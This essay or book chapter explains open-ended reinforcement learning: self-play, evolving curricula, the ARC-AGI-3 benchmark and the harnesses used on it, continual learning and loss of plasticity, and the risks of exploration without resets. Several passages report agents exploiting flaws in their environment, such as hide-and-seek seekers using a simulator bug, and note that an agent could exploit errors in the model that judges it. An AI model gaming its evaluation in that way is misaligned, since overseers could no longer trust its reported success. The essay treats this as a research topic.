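Self-play can also produce skills that nobody rewarded directly. In 2019, OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders responded by locking the ramps before hiding. The seekers then found a flaw in the simulator that let them ride on top of a box, so the hiders locked the boxes too. After six such strategies, neither side had an obvious next move in that playground.

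A single agent can also set problems for itself. In *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 method, a language model writes small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model's reward for writing a puzzle is the share of its attempts that fail, except that a puzzle it never solves earns 0. A puzzle it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

### Obstacle courses that evolve

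POET, which researchers at Uber presented in 2019, applies the same idea to environments. It keeps a population of pairs, each with an obstacle course and a two-legged simulated walker, and repeats these steps:

1. Each walker trains on its own course.
2. When a walker does well enough, the program makes altered copies of its course, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller stump.
3. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and favours those least like earlier courses.
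4. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, the visitor's policy takes over.
5. When there are too many courses, it removes the oldest.

The fourth step can help a walker lose a bad habit. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it had to stand up. When the copy returned to flat ground, it outperformed the original. POET also solved difficult courses that the same learning method couldn't solve by training on them from the start.

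### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who wants a robust robot might train it on the levels where it does worst, but some of those levels are impossible. *Regret* avoids this problem by comparing the robot with the best it could have done:

regret on a level = best possible return − the robot's return

| Orchard | Best possible return | Robot's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, with trees near the dock | 10 | 10 | 0 |
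| Trees beyond a ditch with a narrow bridge | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Every tree behind a locked fence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does worst in the fenced orchard but has nothing to learn there. Its regret is highest in the orchard with the bridge.

The best possible return is usually unknown. PAIRED, a 2020 method, estimates it with a second agent. A third network designs levels and is rewarded when the second agent does much better than the first. Other methods use the best return the agent itself has achieved on a level.

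ACCEL, from 2022, finds levels by editing old ones:

1. It starts with very simple levels, such as an empty orchard.
2. Some of the time, it generates a new level and runs the robot there without updating the policy. If the estimated regret is high, it stores the level.
3. The rest of the time, it draws a stored level, favouring those with high regret. It runs the robot there and updates the policy.
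4. It makes small edits to that level, such as adding a ditch, and runs the robot on the edited version without updating the policy.
5. If regret on the edited level is high enough, it stores that level too, and drops a less useful one if the store is full.

The levels get harder as the robot improves. Suppose practice raises its return in the bridge orchard from 3 to 8. Regret there falls from 6 to 1, so the level comes up less often and a copy with two ditches, where regret is 5, comes up more often.

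*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends this method to competitive games. The hardest opponent on average and the hardest level on average don't necessarily make the hardest combination, so the extended version, MAESTRO, chooses them together. It keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent. During training, laser-tag arenas gained more walls and racing tracks more sharp turns. Samvelyan also uses regret to find weaknesses in a trained agent. A program changes the starting positions in simulated football and keeps those where a strong agent does much worse than other agents would. Some of these positions exposed mistakes with the offside rule.

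Regret can also stay high when there is nothing to learn. Suppose one of two paths hides a pit, and the robot can't see which. A robot that knew the safe path would get 10, but one that has to guess averages 5, so regret never falls below 5. Like the noisy television, this level could occupy the learner forever. Rutherford and colleagues reported in 2024 that common estimates of regret mostly reflect the agent's success rate. They got better results by choosing levels with a high p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This value is largest when the agent succeeds half the time.

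### Worlds with many games

In 2021, DeepMind applied automatic task selection on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world. A program combined landscapes, objects and other players into games, with goals such as holding a particular object or keeping an opponent out of sight. It chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The trained agents could make progress in games they had never seen, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, though they always received a description of the goal.

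The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, followed in 2023. Its version of XLand added hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. For example, a black pyramid and a yellow sphere might turn into the object the agent needs. AdA tried each task several times and remembered the earlier attempts, so it could test a combination once and use the result later. Its network didn't change during a test. On new hand-designed tasks, AdA adapted within minutes, about as fast as human players.

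More recent projects use a neural network to generate the world itself. A *learned world simulator* predicts what an agent would see after each action. Dreamer 4, published in September 2025, learned a simulator of Minecraft from recorded play and then trained its policy inside the simulator. The policy occasionally mined diamonds in the real game without having practised there, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or agent can explore for a few minutes. In November 2025, the company had SIMA 2, a game-playing agent based on its Gemini models, practise in such worlds. Gemini generated tasks and estimated how well the agent had done, and the experience helped train later versions.

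Each of these methods removes one limit on the supply of tasks and leaves another.

| Source of tasks | What can change | Where the task space ends |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play in Go | The opponent's skill | The rules of Go |
| POET | The size and arrangement of obstacles | The kinds of obstacle the program can draw |
| XLand and AdA | Landscapes, goals and hidden rules | Combinations of a fixed set of objects and relations |
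| Absolute Zero | Programs and their inputs | Puzzles that a Python interpreter can check |
| Genie 3 | Almost any scene a person can describe | A few minutes of consistency, and no built-in measure of success |

Learned simulators offer the widest range of possible tasks, but those tasks are the hardest to score. An agent could exploit errors in the model that judges its attempts, or in the simulator itself, as the hide-and-seek players did. Language models can write new games as programs, as Habitats does. Success in these games is easy to measure, but the games are limited to goals that a program can check.

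### A test without stated rules

If training on many worlds teaches an agent to cope with new ones, the agent should do well in a world it has been told almost nothing about. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the best-known test of this kind in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public and the rest private.

On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

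The agent has to work out what its actions do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one of the games. On the first level, the player has to find an object that changes the shape of a key, then use the key to open a door. The second level adds objects that supply more moves, on the third the key's colour also matters, and on the last the player can see only part of the map. The reward is sparse because finishing a level is the only sign of success.

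Designing such games required a small studio, and the developers often found it harder to come up with new ideas than to write working code. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy opening levels.

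Ten members of the public tried each game. The designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level, which is what the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means. For each level, the score compares the agent's number of actions, a, with the number taken by a fairly typical successful person, h:

level score = [the smaller of h/a and 1.15]²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Official runs stop at about five times the human number of actions, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15, so an agent that matches people on the first four and fails the last scores 67%.

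A low score can therefore have different causes. An agent that finishes every level slowly might get 25%, and one that matches people on two of five levels and then gets stuck gets 20%. A score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

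### From under 1% to 100%

Language models did badly at first. In a 2025 preview with six games, a program based on GPT-4.1 solved five levels of the three private games, while an agent that pressed buttons at random solved six. Rudakov and colleagues did much better with a program that learned nothing. The program recorded every screen it saw and every action it tried there, then took the shortest route to an untried action. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. This worked because the same action on the same screen always had the same result, and because the program could take up to 96,000 steps per game. Under the later scoring rule, a search would score 0.01% if it took 100 times as many actions as a person.

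When the full ARC-AGI-3 test appeared in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its *harness*, the program that relays observations and actions between the model and the game and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

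The Foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) compares the scores of leading models under the two official harnesses. The standard harness passes on only the notes a model writes for itself. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
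|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The competition was for agents that run offline on limited hardware, and Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100%, remains unclaimed. Many smaller models still fail almost completely. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%.

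These results settle whether AI can efficiently work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games, but it is less certain how unfamiliar the games were. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them, and suggests that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' colour code correctly without being told it. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

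### What memory and the harness added

In July, OpenAI found out why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so poorly. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its replies. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. The model therefore had to keep working out the game again from what was left. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

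Memory also raised GPT-6 Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the provider adapter, it scored about 98% at either setting.

The March rules had excluded harnesses from the official ranking, on the grounds that a model with general intelligence shouldn't need special help. The ranking now includes both kinds of result. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts settings that a provider offers to all its customers and didn't develop for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This seems reasonable, since a person who takes the test also remembers their earlier thoughts.

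Other harnesses give the model more than memory. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games as a coding agent that could store files and write programs. The table combines these results with OpenAI's.

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Original official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and history summarised | 38.3% |
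| General coding agent | 89.6% |
| The same agent, told to stop and report when unsure | 91.0% |
| The same, with a script that restarts lost games | 93.3% |
| Coding agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

The same model thus scored between 13% and 98%. The largest jump has several possible causes. The coding agent could see images, run programs and take up to 1,500 actions on a level. It also started with much more information. Its instructions included the facts that the games were predictable, that later levels extended earlier ones and that certain keys usually meant up or down. They also included its goals, which were to reach a state called WIN, avoid GAME_OVER and use as few actions as possible. The better versions used more computation as well, so Rodionov can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of more computation.

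A harness can also be too specialised. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had already happened in the game, and use it to plan. They scored about 99%, partly because they had another model play any game that went badly and kept the better result.

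Experience doesn't always help either. In a separate test, Rodionov gave agents seven practice mazes with open maps before a scored one. Practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 2 to 9 points. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 2 points at one level of effort and had mixed effects at another. Newer models may be better at learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game.

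In most of these runs, as on the island, the agents recorded what they learned as text. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. It tested guesses with short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Nobody trained its network on the test games, and it had no learned policy for exploring. However, one submission used a network already improved by reinforcement learning.

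### Finding a goal and choosing one

*ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and connects it with an agent's own drive. However, the agent only has to infer somebody else's goal, because the official prompt says "Your goal is to win" and a designer has already decided what winning means in each game. Inferring a goal is useful, since an agent that couldn't do it would need detailed instructions for everything, but it differs from deciding that something is worth doing. On the island, there was no winning state to find. Deleting the sentence about winning from the prompt would be a simple way to test how much of the behaviour depends on it.

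The agents also had help from what they already knew. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) had 64 people think aloud while playing the public games, and compared 144 successful human runs with 119 successful runs by language models in specialised harnesses. Both groups often likened the games to ones they knew. One person took an object for a pipe from Super Mario, and a model recognised a version of the puzzle Lights Out. Models correctly identified 7% to 11% of the rules before seeing them in action, while people identified 4%.

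People were more willing than models to act without a theory. When looking for information, people took 41% of their actions just to see what would happen, with no particular guess in mind, compared with 11% for models. When unsure of the goal, models had a guess about it on 79 of 83 occasions, and people on 36 of 57. Having a guess ready is efficient when the game resembles something familiar, but it could be a handicap in a world where the familiar guesses are all wrong. Liu and colleagues propose building tests set in such worlds. The counts cover only thoughts that people said aloud or models wrote down, and they exclude everyone who failed.

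### Work that nobody can easily check

An agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game gets a signal when it finishes a level, but much real work has no such signal. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones.

There is good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs a way to check answers, and developers can give a model far more practice on problems that have one. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on their answers. A checkable task can still be extremely hard. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove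 for more than 160 years. Finding the proof took new ideas, but others could then check it step by step.

According to OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research agents, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. How easily the results can be checked doesn't easily explain this difference. Code that serves models is fairly easy to test for correct output and speed, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy can require judgement. The size of the existing program, the seriousness of a mistake and the amount of unwritten knowledge involved may matter as much as whether the result can be checked.

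A fairer comparison would use two tasks that differ only in how success is checked. The orchard's owner could ask an agent to arrange 100 trees for the largest harvest in a simulator, and then to arrange the same trees so that the family will enjoy walking among them. The agent can score its own attempts at the first task thousands of times a day. For the second, it has to predict the opinions of a few people, who may not know what they like until they have walked there. Many goals that an agent might set for itself over a long life would be like the second task.

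The ARC Prize Foundation is planning a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test invention through tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Its designers will need a way to score ideas they didn't anticipate.

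## Worlds that change and mistakes that cannot be undone

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same while an agent plays, and the agent can restart a game it has lost. But an orchard robot works for years while trees die and people move the dock, and it cannot recover from a fall into the river. Its neural network may also become worse at learning over time, even if the orchard never changes.

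### When old experience misleads

A learned policy summarises past experience, so it goes wrong when the environment changes. Suppose a northern tree has given the robot five apples on each of 1,000 visits, and a southern tree gives three. A disease then cuts the northern yield to one. If the robot judges each tree by its average over all visits, it needs another 1,000 visits before the northern average falls to three. If it instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, it switches to the southern tree after seven visits.

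Adapting faster makes the estimate less reliable. When yields vary by chance, the second estimate is about as accurate as an average over the last 19 visits, so a few bad days could lead the robot to stop visiting a good tree. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme Sutton co-wrote, proposes that an agent learn slowly about parts of its environment that seem stable and faster when they start to change.

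The robot notices the disease because it keeps visiting the sick tree, but it would not notice an improvement in a tree it had stopped visiting. Suppose the robot gives up two apples each time it visits a neglected tree, and at some point in 1,000 days that tree may start yielding four more apples a day than the robot's favourite. If the robot checks every 50 days, it gives up 40 apples when nothing changes and could miss nearly 200 after an improvement. If it checks every 10 days, it gives up 200 apples when nothing changes but would miss fewer than 40 after an improvement. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves a trade-off of this kind for bandits in which one option improves once. When rewards are more predictable, the agent needs fewer trials to evaluate each option, but it still has to keep checking the ones it isn't using.

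### Why no learner can keep up with unlimited change

*Dynamic regret* measures how much an agent loses by adapting too slowly:

dynamic regret = sum over all steps of (reward of the best policy at that moment − reward of the agent)

Regret depends on whether a policy is compared with the best fixed policy or with the best policy at each moment. Suppose one tree gives ten apples a day for 50 days while another gives none, and then they swap for 50 days. A robot that always visits the first tree collects 500 apples. It has no regret compared with the best fixed choice, because always visiting the other tree would also have given it 500. Its dynamic regret is 500, because it would have collected 1,000 if it had switched trees on day 51.

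How small dynamic regret can be depends on the *variation budget* B, the total amount by which the environment changes over T steps. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves that for a family of bandit problems, every learner faces some sequence of changes that costs it at least on the order of

B^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

for a fixed number of features that describe the options. The proof builds a difficult world as follows:

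1. Divide the T steps into blocks of H steps each.
2. At the start of each block, secretly choose again which option is best.
3. Make the best option better by only about 1/√H, so that H steps are barely enough to identify it.
4. The learner then loses about √H in each block. There are T/H blocks, so it loses about T/√H in total.

Shorter blocks hurt the learner more but require more change, which the budget B limits. Choosing the shortest blocks that B allows gives the formula.

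Dividing by T gives an average loss per step of about (B/T)^(1/3). If the total change is 1 however long the agent runs, this average falls from 0.1 after 1,000 steps to 0.01 after a million. If the world keeps changing at the same rate, B grows in proportion to T and the average loss never shrinks. In the extreme case where somebody picks the best of ten trees at random every morning, no amount of experience helps the robot choose. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds the same dependence on time and change in problems where actions also affect later situations.

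Learners can come close to this limit by periodically discarding old experience and starting again. In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020), the learner restarts four times as often when the environment changes eight times as much. One version of the method estimates the amount of change while running, so the designer doesn't need to know it beforehand.

These results assume worst-case change, but real change often follows a pattern. If the two trees swapped every 50 days, a robot that knew the date could learn the whole cycle and would no longer see any change in the rules. A restart would discard the experience it needs to learn the cycle.

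### Networks that forget and networks that stop learning

Even when a learner has enough time to adapt, its neural network may be unable to. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of old skills during new training. The robot uses many of the same connections to drive on mud and on dry ground, so practicing on mud in autumn can make it worse on dry ground in spring. *Loss of plasticity* is a declining ability to learn anything new. A researcher would test for forgetting by returning the robot to its old orchard, and for loss of plasticity by comparing how well it and an untrained robot learn in a new one.

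Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran the best-known tests of plasticity in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They started with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and paired up 1,000 categories to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. A network trained on 1,200 pictures for each task, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder on average, so any lasting fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

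Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, or worse. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

In a second test, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. Its earlier training helped until it reached about 40 kinds. With all 100, it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures.

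In the third test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. With PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, it walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. When Dohare and colleagues kept the friction constant for 50 million steps, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every episode. This kind of failure can therefore happen even in an unchanging world. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own changing behaviour keeps altering the data it learns from.

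### How a network wears out

A neural network consists of many small *units*. A common type adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Training can make the total negative for every input, so that the unit always outputs 0. Slightly changing its weights then doesn't affect the output, so the learning algorithm stops adjusting them and the unit is effectively dead. In one of Dohare and colleagues' tests, up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks.

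The weights also grew larger, which can slow learning, and many surviving units came to do nearly the same thing. These changes accompanied the decline but do not fully explain it. A training technique called dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, although all three measures stayed about the same as in ordinary training.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few of the least useful units during training. (Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change.) It repeats these steps:

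1. Update all the weights in the usual way.
2. Score each unit by the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps.
3. Exclude units that are too new to have had a fair chance.
4. At a very low rate, select the unit with the lowest score.
5. Give it new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to 0.

A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. A dead unit contributes 0, so it is among the first to be replaced. Replacing it doesn't change the network's output, because the new unit's outgoing weights start at 0. If ordinary training doesn't make the new unit useful, the method eventually replaces it too. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

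The method gave the best results on the paired photographs and eliminated the loss of plasticity in the test with 100 kinds of object. The walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps at constant friction, although the method also needed a slight pull on all the weights towards 0. Without this pull, the results depended heavily on the settings.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a source of randomness, but their results are less clear. L2 regularisation, which pulls weights towards 0, adds no randomness, yet by itself it kept a network improving for at least 5,000 photograph tasks. It worked less well elsewhere, and in the walking test it shrank the weights so much that the robot could not commit to a good way of walking. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity either, but such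 networks can't represent the complicated relationships that people use deep learning for.

Larger networks seem to keep their ability to learn for longer. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a series of languages and tested how well they could still learn a Vietnamese task. Models of every size lost plasticity. The decline began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before it began. The models also deteriorated when the mix of languages stayed the same. Leading models are far larger than 314 million parameters, so they could probably train for much longer before declining, but a delay would not solve the problem for an agent that never stops learning.

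None of this shows that continual backpropagation prevents forgetting. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the network kept training on the old kinds, because Dohare and colleagues wanted to test plasticity separately from forgetting. An orchard robot might not be able to keep practising in old conditions like this, because there might be no dry ground during the autumn.

### A world too big to learn once

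Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents. Javed says in an interview published by Sequoia Capital that the two largest systems in the world could not fully model each other. If they are right, a network cannot learn everything important before its release. Like every agent, it has to use approximations, and it does best to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

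Suppose the robot can remember the ripening times of only ten trees, and it spends a month in each of the orchard's ten rows of ten trees. If it never updates its memory, it knows the ripening time of, on average, one tree in the row where it is working, but if it learns each new row on arrival, it soon knows all ten. Learning continually is better here, even though nothing in the orchard changes.

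A realistic test of the hypothesis would need a large enough world. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two requirements for such a world: extra capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best possible agent of any finite size should never stop learning. Researchers often meet the second requirement by limiting the agent's memory, which can seem arbitrary. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) instead treats the agent as part of the computation that produces its world, so the world is always bigger than the agent. In a test built on this idea, deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep learning new predictions, while deep linear networks did better and improved further as their size increased.

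The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't determine how much continual learning a given job needs. A robot with enough memory for 100 trees could learn this orchard once. Go has far more positions than any network could store, yet AlphaZero's finished policy plays extremely well without further training.

### Oak Lab's plan

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. They want to replace much of standard deep learning rather than improve it. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes their goal as a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. It would learn from each moment as it happens, without storing the data to train on later.

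Part of the plan is to give every weight its own step size, which the agent also learns. Weights that encode reliable old knowledge would hardly change, while those for the dock's current position could change quickly. Sutton's IDBD algorithm does this by raising a weight's step size when successive corrections move the weight in the same direction, and lowering it when they cancel out. Oak Lab's first research post presents a version for neural networks. In the post's tests, this version learned a real pattern hidden among random signals, while the standard method spread its corrections over everything and fit the noise.

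Another part is to keep generating new units and testing whether they are useful, as continual backpropagation does. Sutton believes the two parts together make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". According to Javed, they can't simply be added to an existing language model, because the model has to learn its step sizes from the beginning, along with everything else.

The agent would also have to form its own abstractions. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the summary of a talk by Sutton, outlines a cycle in five steps. In the orchard, the robot might

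1. form a new feature, such as "the gate is open"
2. set itself the problem of making that feature true
3. learn to open the gate
4. learn to predict where things will stand once it has done so
5. use this prediction to plan a trip to the next field.

The cycle would supply some of the goals that people now choose, but a feature could be useless, like an arrangement of fallen leaves.

Most of this is still a plan. Javed concedes that the 20-watt goal is impossible with today's hardware, since storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. Sutton expects computers to become about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so the equivalent goal today is 2,000 watts. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than current ones at first, so a weak first agent wouldn't show whether the method is promising or has failed.

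### Fixed networks that take notes

Most current agents instead keep their networks fixed after training and adapt by writing things down, as agents did on the simulated island and in most of the ARC-AGI-3 runs.

Dynamic regret depends only on behaviour, and notes can change behaviour quickly even in a system whose weights never change, though Sutton objects that such a system isn't learning. If the owner moves the dock, a robot that writes "the dock is now behind the barn" has adapted after one observation. A network that adjusts its weights slightly at each step might need hundreds of trips.

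Notes also avoid some of the problems of continual training. Writing a new note doesn't overwrite the old ones or make any of the network's units permanently inactive. People can read, correct or delete a note. A developer can also test the network once before release, whereas a network that keeps changing might lose its good behaviour along with its other skills. The common alternative, training a new network from scratch on old and new data together, can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

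Javed's best counterexample is a person who loses the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk by watching their feet. Written instructions probably couldn't replace those years of practice, and a robot with a worn motor might also need thousands of small adjustments. Notes suit knowledge that an agent can put into words or a program. They also need upkeep, because an agent can read only so much before each decision and may keep trusting a wrong note, as on the island.

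Javed acknowledges that the programming company Cursor already updates the weights of some of its models using data from many users. Pooling the data makes each update less destructive, but one user can't easily teach the model something that only they need. Weight updates and written memory can also work together. An agent could note each discovery immediately, then train on the notes that prove reliable. So far, written memory has the stronger results over hours or days, but nobody has shown that either approach can keep an agent improving for years.

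### Learning without a reset

Almost all the experiments in this section let the agent fail and start again. When the walking robot jumped too high, the episode ended and a program put it back at the start. *Reset-free learning* removes these automatic resets.

A common approach is to train one policy to attempt the task and another to return the robot to its starting position. The return policy can also provide a warning. Suppose the robot estimates a 95% chance of returning from flat ground and a 60% chance from the edge of a muddy slope. If its limit is 90%, it turns back before it reaches the slope. But the estimate depends on the robot's experience, and a robot that has never been stuck may greatly overestimate its chance of returning.

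In *single-life learning*, the agent gets only one attempt to complete a task. It may have experience from elsewhere, but it may also meet an obstacle it has never seen. Learning methods are usually judged by the final policy, so one that teaches a robot to cross a ditch after 500 falls counts as a success. In single-life learning, that method fails at the first fall if the robot can't climb out.

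Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that an environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Without this assumption, careful exploration may not be enough for an agent to do well.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an asymptotically optimal agent can't avoid disaster. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected return eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best available from its current position. This definition doesn't penalize past mistakes. An agent trapped in a pit can still meet it by doing as well as possible from inside the pit.

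Imagine that an old bridge in the orchard seems to lead nowhere. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot crosses the bridge ten times and then never again.
2. There is a possible world that matches its experience exactly, except that the eleventh crossing would bring the highest possible reward forever.
3. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it would also stop after ten crossings in that one, and would never come close to the best return.
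4. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every possible world therefore can't stop. It has to keep trying every course of action in every situation that keeps recurring.
5. If each crossing has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving n crossings is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches 0.

The agent survives only if it becomes unable to destroy itself, for instance because the bridge has gone and nothing else dangerous is within reach. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, since an advanced agent that could find no way to destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act. The theorem assumes that the real world doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, because an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring.

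How long "eventually" takes depends on how often the robot tries the bridge. The table assumes a 1% risk per crossing and counts the crossings a surviving robot would make.

| Chance of crossing at step t | Average crossings in a million steps | Survives a million steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10,000 | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 1/t | 14 | 87% | 0% |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 98% | 98% |

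With the second schedule, losing half the robots would take about 10³⁰ steps, which at one step per second is far longer than the age of the universe. So the theorem doesn't imply that a curious robot will soon destroy itself. The third schedule is safer because the robot almost certainly stops crossing at some point, but for the same reason, the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee is also stronger than anyone needs, because it covers every computable world, including those where a useless bridge leads to paradise on the millionth crossing. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough up would lead to flight, and was right not to try it. The result matters because it rules out testing every possibility, which is a natural ideal for an open-ended agent.

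### Caution and prior knowledge

An agent that weighs possibilities by how likely they are can decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it may give 0 forever. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to the second lever never giving a reward and 25% to it giving one from the start. With γ = 0.9, and returns scaled so that 1 is the maximum, trying the second lever once at the beginning has an expected return of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always using the first. After a failed try at step 100, another try has an expected return of at most about 0.455, so the agent has a good reason to stop, though it might be wrong.

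Designers can add caution in other ways, such as penalizing risk, planning for the worst plausible outcome, or forbidding actions the agent probably couldn't reverse. Each also prevents some discoveries. For example, a robot that crossed only the bridges it was sure it could recross would never explore what was beyond the others.

How well caution works depends on what the agent already knows. Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising children. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are repairable, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try. Language models get some of this knowledge from people's accounts of accidents, including fatal ones that the victims could not have learned from themselves. This knowledge is least reliable in a very new environment,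 where the dangers may not resemble any described in the training text.

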